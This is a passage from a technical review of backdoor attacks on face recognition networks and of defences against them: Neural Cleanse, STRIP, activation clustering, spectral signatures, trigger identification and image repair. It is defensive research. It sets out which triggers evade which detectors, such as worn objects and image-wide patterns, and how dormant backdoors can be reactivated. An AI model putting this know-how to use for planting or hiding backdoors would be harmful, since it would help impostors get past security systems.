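Finding the target was harder than detecting the backdoor. Neural Cleanse flagged only the true target on PubFig and the watermark model, and one extra person on the other VGG-Face model. On YouTube Faces it flagged 24 people, only one of whom was the target, a precision of about 4%. Wang and colleagues do not consider this a problem, because the model confuses the other 23 people with others unusually easily, and repairing the model for them too lowers accuracy by less than one point. This is reasonable if the plan is to repair the model anyway, but someone who wants to know whom the attacker meant to impersonate still has 24 candidates.

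The reconstructed triggers also varied in how closely they matched the originals. The one for YouTube Faces was in the same corner as the original and had size 22.8, compared with 25. For the VGG-Face models, the search found patterns that were six to eleven times smaller than the originals and in a different part of the image. These patterns worked at least as well as the originals because the other team's method had created a backdoor that many patterns could activate.

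Neural Cleanse assumes that most identities are clean, and on YouTube Faces it stopped working when more than about 29% of them were targets. It also assumes that the trigger works for anyone who uses it. If the trigger works only for certain people, the search has to cover every pair of source and target. This multiplies the running time by the number of identities, which for YouTube Faces would raise it from 5.2 hours to about nine months. Wang and colleagues suggested a shortcut but tested the pairwise search only on handwritten digits.

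### Repair by pruning and unlearning

Pruning a neuron means setting its output to zero. Wang and colleagues ranked the neurons in one layer by how much more strongly they responded to photographs with the reconstructed trigger than to clean ones. They then pruned them, starting with the highest-ranked, until the reconstructed trigger no longer worked.

The results of pruning depended heavily on the layer. The second-to-last layer of the YouTube Faces model has only 160 neurons, and pruning it lowered ASR to 1.6% but also lowered clean accuracy from 97.55% to 81.4%. Pruning the last convolutional layer instead brought ASR below 1% on both YouTube Faces and PubFig and lowered accuracy by less than 0.8 points.

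On the VGG-Face model with the square trigger, pruning 30% of the neurons reduced the success rate of the reconstructed trigger to 10.1%, but the original trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. A defender, who can test only with the reconstructed trigger, would have concluded that the repair had largely succeeded.

Unlearning worked better. Wang and colleagues added the reconstructed trigger to some training photographs, kept the correct names and trained the model for one more pass. For most models they used 10% of the original training data and put the trigger on a fifth of those images. They used all of PubFig's training data because it has so few images. As a control, they retrained each model on clean images only.

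| Model | Clean accuracy before → after unlearning | ASR before → after unlearning | ASR after retraining on clean images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube Faces | 97.50% → 97.90% | 97.20% → 6.70% | 95.10% |
| PubFig | 95.69% → 97.38% | 97.03% → 6.09% | 93.30% |
| VGG-Face, square | 70.80% → 79.20% | 99.90% → 3.70% | 10.91% |
| VGG-Face, watermark | 71.40% → 78.80% | 97.60% → 0.00% | 0.00% |

For the first two models, the control shows that the reconstructed trigger was responsible for removing the backdoor, since ordinary retraining left it nearly intact. For the VGG-Face models, retraining on clean images accounted for most or all of the removal. It also raised clean accuracy to 79.5%, so the accuracy gains come from the extra training, not from removing the backdoor. The gains may also be partly an artefact. The other team had not said which images it trained on, so Wang and colleagues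 drew 10,000 test images at random from the whole dataset, and many of them may already have been in the models' training data.

PubFig has only 650 test images. The two ASR figures exactly match 621 and 39 out of 640. Assuming ten images per person, this suggests that the test left out the target's own pictures. The results do not include recovery accuracy.

A later US government research programme combined the two columns into a single score. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, call it fidelity:

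fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × (accuracy after / accuracy before)

A defence that does nothing scores 0, which is easier to interpret than the 0.5 it gets under the defence effectiveness rate. The YouTube Faces repair scores 0.93 and the PubFig repair 0.95. The two VGG-Face repairs score 1.08 and 1.10, because extra training can push the accuracy ratio above 1. If the original model was poorly trained, the repaired model can therefore score high even when some backdoor behaviour remains.

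### A few models are a few trials

Neural Cleanse produces one result per model, so each model counts as one trial in a detection test. The YouTube Faces model is therefore a single trial, even though it had 64,150 test images.

On faces, the main experiment had four backdoored models and three clean ones, since both VGG-Face attacks started from the same clean network. Detecting all four backdoored models gives a 95% lower bound of 40% on the detection rate, by the exact binomial formula. No false alarms in three clean models gives an upper bound of 71% on the false alarm rate. With the digit and traffic-sign models included, there were six detections in six backdoored models and no false alarms in five clean ones, which changes the bounds to 54% and 52%. Wang and colleagues also repeated the search with test photographs instead of training photographs and got the same verdicts. This shows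 that the method doesn't depend on the training data, but the repeat adds no trials because it used the same models.

Even these bounds are generous, because they assume the models are independent. Three of the four backdoored face models came from a VGG-Face network, and both models that the team trained itself had a white square trigger in the same corner. To estimate how well a detector will do on an unknown model, researchers need to vary the architecture, the training data, the trigger, the target and the random start.

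Evaluations also need many clean models, which are easy to neglect in a paper about attacks. It takes about 60 clean models without a false alarm to show, with one-sided 95% confidence, that the false alarm rate is below 5%. Each must be trained separately, which takes a lot of compute for large face recognisers.

Reese and colleagues describe TrojAI, a programme run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA. NIST tested teams' detectors on collections of clean and backdoored models that it kept on its own computers. Teams could submit a detector about every 12 hours. Because repeated submissions could let them tune a detector to the test, NIST held back another set of models to check for this. The main score became the AUC, calculated over models instead of images.

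The programme also found "natural trojans", which are shortcuts that a clean model learns from its training data without an attacker's involvement. Someone could exploit one much like a planted trigger, which partly supports the argument that the 23 extra people on YouTube Faces deserved a warning. Because clean models can contain these shortcuts, an unusually small pattern does not prove tampering.

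### How Neural Cleanse fared in 2025 and 2026

*Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025) considers an attacker who controls the training and makes the model learn the backdoor more weakly than its normal task. The target class then stands out less from the others, so its anomaly index falls. In one setting, Neural Cleanse missed half of the backdoored models.

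*LoRA as Oracle* (Arazzi and Nocera, 2026) compared detectors on digits, traffic signs and small object images. Neural Cleanse ranked the true target first in 35.1% of cases, compared with about 80% for two newer methods, K-Arm and MM-BD, and 86.7% for the paper's own detector. One of the three attacks slightly warps the whole image, which a search for a small patch is badly suited to find. These percentages measure how often a method names the right target, which is harder than deciding whether the model has a backdoor.

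*CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) tested an adapted version of Neural Cleanse on 10 clean and 40 backdoored image classifiers based on CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text. Neural Cleanse's verdicts on whole models had an AUC of 0.495, which is no better than guessing. It found the target class in only 4 of the 40 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 140 other classes. Several of the triggers were faint changes to the entire image. Neural Cleanse penalises the total area of the mask, so it tends to change a few pixels drastically and never produces anything close to such a trigger.

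The detector that Jindal and colleagues propose limits how much any pixel may change but lets the pattern cover the whole image. It had an AUC of 0.973 and classified 47 of the 50 models correctly, an accuracy of 94%. Flagging every model as backdoored would have scored 80%. The detector missed two backdoors and raised one false alarm. One false alarm in ten clean models is compatible with a true rate between 0.3% and 45%, so the false alarm rate is still almost unknown even after this much larger test.

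None of these three tests is a direct retest on faces, and the researchers in each were promoting their own method. Neural Cleanse can also perform badly with the wrong settings, so tests run by competitors may understate how well it works. But its weakness against image-wide triggers follows from its objective, so different settings are unlikely to fix it.

The idea behind Neural Cleanse has lasted better than the original program. Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion, which means reconstructing a trigger from the model, arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitions. Arazzi and Nocera find the target differently, but they reconstruct the trigger with nearly the same objective as Neural Cleanse and then use it for unlearning. In their tests, each class repaired by mistake lowered clean accuracy by about two points, whereas Wang and colleagues reported a loss of under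 one point for all their wrongly flagged people together.

### Whether a low attack success rate proves removal

A low ASR after a repair shows that the tested trigger now rarely works. The network may still contain most of what it learned about the trigger, with only the last step, from the trigger to the target's name, blocked. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (NeurIPS), call such backdoors dormant.

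They measure what remains with the backdoor existence coefficient (BEC). They first find the neurons that respond most to the trigger in the backdoored model. They then show triggered images to the backdoored model, the repaired model and a clean model, and calculate how similar the activity of these neurons is. If s is the similarity to the backdoored model in one layer, then

BEC = average over layers of (s of repaired model − s of clean model) / (1 − s of clean model).

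A clean model has a BEC of 0 and the unrepaired model has a BEC of 1. If the repaired model's similarity is 0.9 and the clean model's is 0.5 in every layer, the BEC is 0.8. Across several repair methods, Zhu and colleagues found that the BEC often stayed high when ASR was close to zero.

They then tested whether a slightly altered version of the original trigger could reactivate the backdoor. On small object images, the Neural Cleanse repair had left ASR unchanged for four of seven attacks, so those backdoors did not need reactivating. For the other three, it had reduced ASR to an average of 1.8%. The altered triggers raised this to about 95% when the attacker had full knowledge of the repaired model, and to about 43% when the attacker could only query the model and see its scores.

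A carefully optimised pattern can fool clean networks too, so these numbers alone do not prove that the old backdoor survived. Zhu and colleagues found that the full-knowledge attack succeeded 61.7% of the time on clean models and 79.3% on repaired ones, averaged over their datasets and networks. The repaired models were clearly more vulnerable, but most of the success would have occurred without any backdoor. The BEC is more direct evidence, and in most cases it was strongly correlated with how well the altered triggers worked. Calculating it requires the original trigger and a clean model for comparison, so a researcher who planted the backdoor can do it, but a company that has just repaired a downloaded recogniser normally cannot.

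Other studies test repairs by training the model further. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) proposes "post-purification robustness", a measure of how well a repaired model resists attempts to bring the backdoor back. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) applies a test of this kind to a model that describes pictures. After repair by pruning, as few as 50 new poisoned samples made ASR high again. ASR rose much more slowly after the study's own repair, which removes the directions in the weights that the backdoor uses. This suggests that some repairs remove more of the backdoor than others, but Reese and colleagues still regard complete removal as an unsolved problem.

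The 2026 experiment cannot show whether the 50 samples reactivated an old backdoor or planted a new one, because it compares repaired models with an unrepaired one but not with a model that was clean from the start. Chen and colleagues planted their sunglasses backdoor with 57 poisoned images in a model that had never had one.

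## Defences retested against glasses, hats and other worn triggers

When Wang and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on faces, every trigger was a mark added to the image by software. Real sunglasses sit slightly differently on each face, and their appearance changes with the light and the angle of the head. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) photographed people wearing everyday objects, trained backdoored recognisers on the photographs, and tested Neural Cleanse and three other defences on those recognisers. They describe an earlier trial of real glasses by Chen and colleagues as small, with mixed results.

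### Ten volunteers and seven objects

The dataset contains 3,205 phone photographs of ten volunteers, taken indoors and outdoors. The volunteers wear no trigger in 535 of them and one of seven objects in the other 2,670: coloured dot stickers, sunglasses, an outlined temporary face tattoo, a filled-in one, white tape, a bandana or clip-on earrings. Hats appear only in a later test of objects that resemble a trigger.

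Wenger and colleagues retrained the last layers of three face recognition networks (VGG16, DenseNet and ResNet50) to identify the ten volunteers. Poisoned images made up 25% of the training data. For each object, they made each volunteer the target in turn and averaged the results.

| Object worn | VGG16: clean accuracy / ASR | DenseNet: clean accuracy / ASR | ResNet50: clean accuracy / ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
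| Dot stickers | 98% / 100% | 90% / 96% | 90% / 98% |
| Sunglasses | 100% / 100% | 99% / 94% | 100% / 100% |
| Tattoo, outline | 99% / 99% | 92% / 95% | 90% / 99% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 99% / 99% | 93% / 95% | 90% / 99% |
| White tape | 98% / 98% | 94% / 81% | 97% / 95% |
| Bandana | 100% / 98% | 94% / 98% | 100% / 99% |
| Earrings | 92% / 69% | 63% / 85% | 89% / 58% |

Recognisers without a backdoor were 99% to 100% accurate. The test set was a fifth of the clean photographs, or about 107, so even a perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 96.6%. This bound assumes that photographs of the same ten people are independent.

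The recognisers without a backdoor also had an ASR of 10%, which suggests that the test included the target's own photographs. Leaving those photographs out would hardly change an ASR near 100%, but would lower the 58% for earrings on ResNet50 to about 53% if the recogniser always named the target correctly.

Earrings worked badly as triggers because the networks relied mostly on the middle of the face. When Wenger and colleagues edited the images to move the earrings there, the attack success rate (ASR) on VGG16 rose to 99%, and when they moved the sunglasses down to the neck, the ASR for sunglasses fell to 81%. Off-face triggers also lowered clean accuracy. Wenger and colleagues think this happened because the network could not make much use of the trigger and instead associated the target's name with facial features that happened to be in the poisoned images.

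The attack was fairly robust otherwise. Video frames of volunteers in the bandana, filmed with a different phone in a new place, still activated the backdoor 95% of the time. Recognisers trained on images with digitally pasted sunglasses or bandanas also responded to the real objects. But the attacker needed to poison 15% to 25% of the training data, a far larger share than in the sunglasses attack by Chen and colleagues. *Robust Backdoor Attacks against Deep Neural Networks in Real Physical World* (2021) reports that poisoning 0.5% of the data gave an ASR below 11% under varied physical conditions, while its own attack, which prepares the poisoned images for such conditions, reached 82%.

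### STRIP and how it sets its threshold

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) proposed a detector that checks each image at test time by blending it with many clean ones and running the recogniser on every blend. If the original face is clean, the recogniser's predictions for the blends should be uncertain. If the face has a trigger that remains visible in the blends, the recogniser should keep predicting the target identity with high confidence.

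STRIP measures uncertainty by entropy. If the recogniser gives person i the probability yₙᵢ in blend n, the score over N blends is

H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σᵢ yₙᵢ log₂ yₙᵢ.

A blend contributes 1 bit if the recogniser splits the probability equally between two people, and 0.08 bits if it assigns 99% to one person and 1% to another. STRIP flags the image if H is at or below a threshold.

Gao and colleagues describe H as the randomness of the predicted classes, but the formula averages the uncertainty within each blend and doesn't measure whether the predicted name changes from one blend to the next. If a recogniser confidently gave a different name for every blend of a clean image, H would be near zero and STRIP would flag the image.

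The defender has no triggered images, so the threshold has to be set using clean ones. Gao and colleagues calculate H for a set of clean images, assume that the values follow a normal distribution, and choose the share of clean images they are willing to flag. To flag 1%, the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations below the mean. In one test on small object images, the mean was 0.97 and the standard deviation 0.30, which gives a threshold of about 0.27, though they used 0.28.

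STRIP misses triggered images that score above the threshold. With the threshold set for 1% false alarms, it missed none of 2,000 triggered images in the tests on objects and traffic signs. By the rule of three, the true miss rate could still be as high as 0.15%. On handwritten digits with a small square trigger, it missed 1.85%, despite the paper's claim that this setting always kept misses below 1%. None of these tests used faces.

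The real false alarm rate may differ from the 1% target. It will be higher if H has more very low values than a normal distribution predicts, or if the people at the door look different from those in the clean images. A test should therefore count false alarms on new clean images.

### The two meanings of "false acceptance"

Gao and colleagues use "false acceptance rate" to mean the share of triggered images that STRIP misses. In biometrics, the term means the share of impostors whom the system accepts as somebody else. The two rates can differ greatly for the same face recognition system.

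The detector in the first section's worked example has a false acceptance rate of 20% in STRIP's sense. If the system turns away everyone it flags, 19% of the impostors wearing the trigger get in. Impostors without the trigger might get in only 0.1% of the time, the rate that a biometric test would normally report as false acceptance.

"False rejection" is ambiguous too. For STRIP it means flagging a clean image, while in biometrics it means failing to match a genuine user. If a system fails to match 3% of genuine users and its detector independently flags 5%, it would turn away about 7.9% in total. Calling STRIP's two error rates the miss rate and the false alarm rate would avoid this confusion.

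### Activation clustering and spectral signatures

The other two defences look for poisoned images in the training data using the network's activations, the numbers that its neurons produce for an image. Suppose Alice is the target and an attacker has labelled photographs of Bob in sunglasses as "Alice". The trained network gives those photographs the same name as genuine ones of Alice, but for a different reason, so the activations may differ too.

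*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) introduced activation clustering, in which the defender trains a network on the suspect data. For each label, the defender then takes the activations of the last hidden layer, reduces them to ten numbers per image, and divides the images into two clusters. The method always finds two clusters, even in clean data, so it needs a further test to decide whether one of them is poisoned.

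The simplest test compares cluster sizes, because clean classes tended to split fairly evenly, whereas a cluster of poisoned images was usually much smaller than the rest. Another test measures how well separated the clusters are. The most reliable but slowest test trains a new network without the suspicious cluster, then uses it to classify the images in that cluster. If the network classifies most of the images labelled "Alice" as "Bob", the cluster is probably poisoned. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues separated poisoned from clean data with nearly 100% accuracy on digits, traffic signs and film reviews.

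Spectral signatures, from Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, give each image an outlier score. For each label, the method averages the activation vectors R(xᵢ) to get R̄ and finds the direction v in which they vary most. The score is

τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)²,

the squared distance from the average along that direction. The defender estimates the largest number of images that could be poisoned, removes one and a half times that number, starting with the highest scores, and trains again from scratch.

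Tran and colleagues prove that the method can separate poisoned from clean images if the squared distance between the two groups' averages is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the poisoned share and σ² limits the variance of each group in any direction. At 10% poisoning, a gap of about 7.7σ is enough, though the method may also work with a smaller one. In their main tests on small images of objects, with 500 poisoned images added to a class of 5,000, the method left at most seven poisoned images, and retraining brought ASR down to about the level of a clean network.

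### What the four defences detected

Wenger and colleagues tested the defences on the six objects other than earrings, again with 25% of the training data poisoned. They set STRIP's threshold for a 5% false alarm rate.

| Object worn | Neural Cleanse: backdoored models detected | Spectral signatures: poisoned images detected | Activation clustering: poisoned images detected | STRIP: triggered images detected |
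|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 60% | 44% | 43% | 34% |
| Sunglasses | 10% | 41% | 47% | 41% |
| Tattoo, outline | 0% | 43% | 54% | 11% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 0% | 44% | 48% | 21% |
| White tape | 30% | 41% | 41% | 39% |
| Bandana | 0% | 45% | 42% | 39% |

With one model per target, Neural Cleanse made ten detections in 60 models. The method searches for small patterns, but object size cannot fully explain these results, because the method never detected the tattoos, which are small.

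STRIP missed between 59% and 89% of the triggered images, depending on the object. Wenger and colleagues explain that worn objects fade when STRIP blends the image with another, whereas bright digital patches stay visible. But faintness alone probably does not defeat STRIP. When Gao and colleagues made a digital trigger 90% transparent, STRIP still missed only 0.1% of the images with it. That trigger had the same pixels in every image, so the network may have learned to recognise it even when faint. This is harder with an object that looks different in each photograph. STRIP also has trouble with make-up triggers, and *MakeupAttack* (2024) reports that no threshold separated them from clean images.

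Removing the images that spectral signatures flagged lowered ASR by less than two percentage points after retraining. With a quarter of the training data poisoned, there are about 143 poisoned images and 428 clean ones. If the filter catches 43% of the poisoned images, about 81 are left, making up at least 16% of the remaining data. That is still within the range the attacker needs, so the small drop in ASR is unsurprising.

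Activation clustering did worse than its detection rates suggest, because it also flagged 58% to 74% of the clean images. It flagged clean images at a higher rate than poisoned ones, which is worse than flagging images at random, where the two rates would be equal.

### Why the training-data detectors failed

Wenger and colleagues argue that both methods rely on poisoned and clean images activating different neurons, and that worn objects break this assumption because similar objects may already occur in clean photographs. They found correlations of 0.33 to 0.86 between the activations for clean and triggered images. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) offers some support for this argument. It studied backdoors in models that had not been poisoned, and activation clustering could not distinguish sets of images with these triggers from clean sets.

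The evidence for this explanation is still weak. Sunglasses should have been the easiest trigger to detect because they had the lowest correlation in the last layer, 0.33. But activation clustering detected them about as often as the filled-in tattoo, which had a correlation of 0.74. Wenger and colleagues also give no correlations for digital patches on the same faces.

Another possible explanation is the small dataset. The attacker labels all 143 poisoned images as the target, who has only about 43 clean training photographs, so about 77% of the images with the target's name are poisoned. Activation clustering's size test assumes that the poisoned cluster is the smaller one, so here it would flag the clean photographs, which fits the high false alarm rate. Spectral signatures also remove the clean images first when most images are poisoned, because the average then lies close to the poisoned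 images and the clean ones become the outliers. Tran and colleagues' proof for the method explicitly assumes that less than half of the images are poisoned.

A digital patch might have defeated both methods under these conditions. Checking this would require the same tests with digital and worn triggers on the same people, with enough clean photographs of the target. The poor results for Neural Cleanse and STRIP are better evidence that worn triggers are harder to detect, because neither method examines the training data or assumes that poisoned images are a minority.

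### Naming the object that activates the backdoor

*Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (Raj, Pal and Arora, 2025) presents a method for finding which object acts as the trigger in a suspect recogniser. The paper appeared online in June 2025, but a 2021 conference had already accepted it, so its results do not reflect recent progress.

The experiment used 50 backdoored networks trained on 1,283 people from YouTube Faces. Each network had a different trigger, chosen from sunglasses, hats, bow ties, fake moustaches and masks of various colours and shapes. Each training set included 500 poisoned images with the trigger object blended in. The attack success rate averaged 99.2%, and clean accuracy was 98.3%.

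The method starts much like Neural Cleanse, by reconstructing a pattern that makes the network identify faces as the target. This pattern usually does not look like a real object, so the program compares it with pictures of 50 candidate accessories. It finds the position and size at which each candidate best matches the pattern and pastes the candidate onto clean faces there. It then ranks the candidates by how often the network identifies these faces as the target. The brute-force alternative skips the reconstruction and tries each candidate at many positions and sizes.

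Top-5 accuracy is the share of networks for which the five highest-ranked candidates include a right answer. The defender's collection did not contain the attacker's exact objects, so an answer counted as right if it had the same type and colour as the attacker's object, such as a red hat. The method was right for 37 of the 50 networks (74%), and brute force for 28 (56%). Five candidates picked at random from the 50 would include any particular one 10% of the time. With 50 networks, the margin of error on the 74% is about 12 percentage points either way.

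The method's advantage over brute force grew when Raj and colleagues added 101 pictures of miscellaneous objects to the candidates. Its top-5 accuracy was 68%, compared with 38% for brute force. They also trained ten networks with triggers that required two objects to appear together. The method identified the right objects in only two of these networks, and brute force in none.

The method can be useful even when it misidentifies the trigger. In 46 of the 50 networks with a single trigger, it found an object that made the network classify more than 80% of images as the target, whether or not the attacker had chosen that object.

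The 74% is the share of backdoored networks on which the method succeeded, not the share of people wearing a trigger whom it would catch. The researchers already knew that each network was backdoored and gave the program the backdoor's target. The output is a list of objects, up to four of which can be wrong even when the answer counts as a success. A guard could use the list to decide what to look for, and an engineer could use it to search the training photographs. A detector such as STRIP can flag a visitor, which this method does not do, but it does not identify the suspicious object.

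Raj and colleagues also tested whether their method could tell backdoored networks from clean ones. The method tried every identity as the target and flagged a network if some object made it classify more than 80% of images as that identity. It detected 94% of the backdoored networks but also flagged five of the ten clean ones, with an AUC of 0.817. Raj and colleagues attribute the false alarms to accidental backdoors in the clean networks. That may be right, but at the measured rate, a buyer who relied on the method would still reject half of all untampered recognisers. With so few clean networks, the true false alarm rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 81%.

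Raj and colleagues pasted these objects onto the photographs digitally, in both training and testing. Wenger and colleagues found that real sunglasses and bandanas can activate a backdoor trained on pasted ones. This makes the result more relevant to real doors, but it does not show that the ranking would be equally accurate if people wore the objects.

### Ordinary accessories as a control

Sunglasses often appear in ordinary photographs, whereas a digital square almost never does. A detector tested only on bare faces and faces with the trigger might therefore just detect glasses. It could have a perfect detection rate and no false alarms in the test and still reject everyone who wears glasses. The test needs a control group of clean images in which people wear ordinary glasses, hats, scarves and make-up that the attacker did not use.

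The number of false alarms depends on how many people wear glasses or hats. Suppose a detector flags 1% of bare faces and 15% of people in ordinary glasses, and a fifth of the 10,000 daily visitors wear glasses. It would stop 380 innocent people a day, 300 of them in glasses, compared with the 100 expected from a test on bare faces.

Wenger and colleagues show that ordinary accessories can also activate the recogniser's backdoor by accident. They photographed volunteers in 26 common accessories and counted how often each one did this. In the models with a bandana trigger, more than half of the accessories activated the backdoor over 50% of the time, with headbands and hats among the worst.

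The sunglasses backdoor was much more specific. The 26 accessories activated it 20% of the time on average, and only one of 15 other pairs of sunglasses activated it at all. This was because three of the ten volunteers wore eyeglasses in their clean training photographs, so the network had learned that glasses alone do not indicate the target. When the researchers removed those three people and retrained the models, all 15 pairs activated the backdoor every time. The same trigger can therefore look specific or indiscriminate depending on what a few people in the training data are wearing.

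*Trembling triggers* notes that earlier studies of face recognition used identical triggers in training and testing, but that the practical danger also depends on how the recogniser responds to triggers that only approximate the original. Some later work deliberately includes similar objects. *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (2024), for example, uses headbands as "false triggers" when the real trigger is a hat or sunglasses.

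An alarm on one of these control images is a false alarm if the recogniser would have named the right person. But if an innocent visitor's headband has activated the backdoor, the detector has prevented a misidentification, even though nobody was attacking. Counting both as false alarms makes the detector look worse than it is, so a study should report, for each accessory, how often the detector raised an alarm and how often the recogniser named the target.

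It also helps to run the photographs with the real trigger through a recogniser that has no backdoor. A bandana can hide half the face, so some errors may have nothing to do with the attack.

The control group needs enough images of each accessory. Showing that the false alarm rate is below 1% for people in ordinary glasses takes about 300 images of people wearing them, and images of bare faces do not count towards that total.

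## Removing the trigger from the image on VGGFace2

When a detector such as STRIP flags a visitor's image, a system can repair the image and try to recognise the person instead of turning them away. Repair methods remove the suspected trigger, fill the gap with plausible image content and pass the result to the same recogniser, which still contains its backdoor. Two teams tested such methods on VGGFace2, in 2019 and 2023. Their results are now outdated because newer methods use stronger image generators, but both teams reported recovery accuracy on faces as well as ASR.

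### The three outcomes of a repaired image

Suppose a test has 1,000 triggered images, none of which shows the target. Before the repair, the recogniser identifies 980 of them as the target. Afterwards it identifies 20 as the target, 600 as the right person and 380 as someone else. ASR has fallen from 98% to 2%, but recovery accuracy is only 60%. ASR would also be 2% after a much better repair that left 20 images identified as the target, 950 as the right person and 30 as someone else, and it might be 2% if a program blurred every face beyond recognition.

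The 380 wrong names can also do harm. Some may belong to people who are allowed through the door, and in every case the entry log records an innocent person's name.

The recogniser can't be expected to be more accurate on repaired images than on clean photographs. If it is 92% accurate on the same faces without the trigger, a perfect repair would recover about 92% of them, and the repair in the example falls 32 points short of that.

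This gap between ASR and recovery also occurs in practice. *SemPurify* (Yu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) compared six repair methods on Imagenette, which contains photographs of ten kinds of object, with a faint cartoon elephant blended over each triggered picture. The masked-autoencoder method described below had the lowest ASR, 0.68%, but also the lowest recovery accuracy, 42.71%. After this repair, the classifier gave about 57% of the pictures a wrong label other than the target. The method with the highest recovery accuracy, 77.65%, had the second-highest ASR.

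### Februus: cutting out the region behind the decision

A trigger that makes the recogniser identify any face as the target must strongly influence its decision. *Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) uses this influence to find the trigger.

They start with GradCAM, an existing technique that draws a heat map of the parts of a picture that contributed most to the predicted name. The last convolutional layer of the network produces a set of feature maps, which are grids of activations aᵢ. If yᶜ is the network's score for the predicted name c, GradCAM gives each map the weight

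αᵢ = (1/Z) Σₖ Σₗ ∂yᶜ/∂aᵢᵏˡ,

the average effect on the score of a small increase at each of the map's Z positions. The heat map is ReLU(Σᵢ αᵢaᵢ), where ReLU sets negative values to zero, so only the areas that support the name remain.

Februus scales the heat map from 0 to 1 and replaces the parts of the image above a threshold with a plain box. The defender sets the threshold once, using clean photographs labelled with names, to remove as large a region as possible while accuracy falls by less than two points. The threshold for VGGFace2 was 0.7.

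Leaving the box in the picture lowered accuracy by up to ten points, so a generative adversarial network fills it in. The network's generator produces content for the gap, and two discriminators learn to tell real pictures from filled ones, one using the whole picture and the other only the filled region. Doan and colleagues trained the generator on photographs with randomly placed gaps, penalising it for differing from the missing pixels and for fills that the discriminators could identify as fake. This training doesn't require the names of the people in the photographs. The full process took about 30 milliseconds per face.

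The face test used a VGG-16 network whose last six layers were retrained to recognise 170 people from VGGFace2. There were 48,498 training images, 10% of them poisoned, and 12,322 test images. The triggers were a tattoo on the face and small national flags on the shirt, which were pasted on digitally.

| Attack | ASR before → after | Recovery accuracy after | Clean accuracy before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
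| One trigger | 100% → 0.00% | 91.78% | 91.86% → 91.79% |
| Two triggers, same target | 100% → 0.01% | 91.28% | 91.87% → 90.56% |
| Several triggers, different targets | 100% → 0.04% | 91.80% | 91.87% → 91.02% |
| Trigger in several pieces | 100% → 0.32% | 91.42% | 91.81% → 91.36% |
| Trigger meant to work for only 50 people | 97.95% → 15.24% | 83.61% | 90.72% → 89.60% |

With one trigger, recovery accuracy almost matched clean accuracy, so nearly all the remaining errors were ones the recogniser would have made anyway. An ASR of exactly zero suggests that the test left out the target's own pictures, because after a successful repair the recogniser would have named the target in most of them. By the rule of three, zero successes in about 12,250 images puts an upper limit on the true ASR of roughly 0.02% if the images are independent, or 1.8% if each of the other 169 people counts as one trial.

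The two percentages in the last row are less consistent with each other. They leave only about 1% of the images for the third outcome, although the recogniser gets about 10% of clean images wrong. They probably have different denominators. If recovery accuracy also covers people for whom the trigger was not meant to work, the accuracy for the 50 affected people could be well below 83.61%.

Some features of the test made the repair easier. Removing a flag from a shirt leaves the whole face intact, and the single-trigger result combines flags and tattoos. The generator had also been trained on other photographs of the same 170 people, so it may fill in their faces better than the faces of people not in its training data.

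### Rebuilding suspicious squares with a masked autoencoder

GradCAM needs access to the network's internals, which a company that rents a recogniser over the internet does not have. *Mask and Restore* (Sun, Pang and colleagues, 2023) repairs images using only the name the recogniser returns. It uses a masked autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct a picture when most of it is hidden. The autoencoder is publicly available and was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of general photographs, so the defender needs no clean faces.

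The autoencoder divides a picture into a 14 × 14 grid of squares. In each of 25 trials, the program hides a random 75% of the squares, reconstructs the picture and runs the recogniser on the result. Each square gets two scores. The image score is high where the reconstructions differ from the original, which is likely at a trigger because the autoencoder is unlikely to reproduce one that is hidden. The label score is the share of the 25 trials in which the square was hidden and the recogniser returned a different name from the original.

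These scores are noisy, so the program refines them ten times. Each time, it picks half of the most suspicious squares, favouring adjacent ones, and rebuilds them. If the name changes, it adds 0.05 to the scores of the rebuilt squares and subtracts 0.05 from the other suspicious ones. If the name stays the same, it does the reverse.

Finally, the program averages the two scores, rebuilds the squares that score above each of five thresholds between 0.4 and 0.6, and merges the five results into one picture for the recogniser. If this would replace more than a quarter of the picture, it raises the thresholds.

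Sun and colleagues also used 170 people from VGGFace2 and poisoned 10% of the training data, but their main recogniser was a ResNet50. They used icons of 15 × 15 pixels as triggers, each covering less than half a percent of the picture. They also ran several other defences on the same task. "Someone else" in the table is what remains after subtracting recovery accuracy and ASR from 100%.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Recovery accuracy | ASR | Someone else |
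|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.5% | 0.0% | 100% | 0.0% |
| Strong blur | 95.2% | 10.4% | 89.4% | 0.2% |
| Shrinking and padding the picture | 88.3% | 54.4% | 38.3% | 7.3% |
| PatchCleanser, modified | 50.7% | 94.7% | 0.0% | 5.3% |
| Februus, with a newer heat map | 65.5% | 89.5% | 5.8% | 4.7% |
| Masked autoencoder, smaller | 91.3% | 92.0% | 1.6% | 6.4% |
| Masked autoencoder, larger | 92.9% | 91.8% | 2.2% | 6.0% |

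PatchCleanser, which masks parts of the image and compares the resulting predictions, has the best ASR and recovery accuracy in the table, but it misidentifies half of all ordinary visitors. The masked autoencoder is the only defence here that does well on all three scores. It still lowers clean accuracy from 95.5% to 92.9%, which means about 260 more misidentifications a day at an entrance with 10,000 visitors a day.

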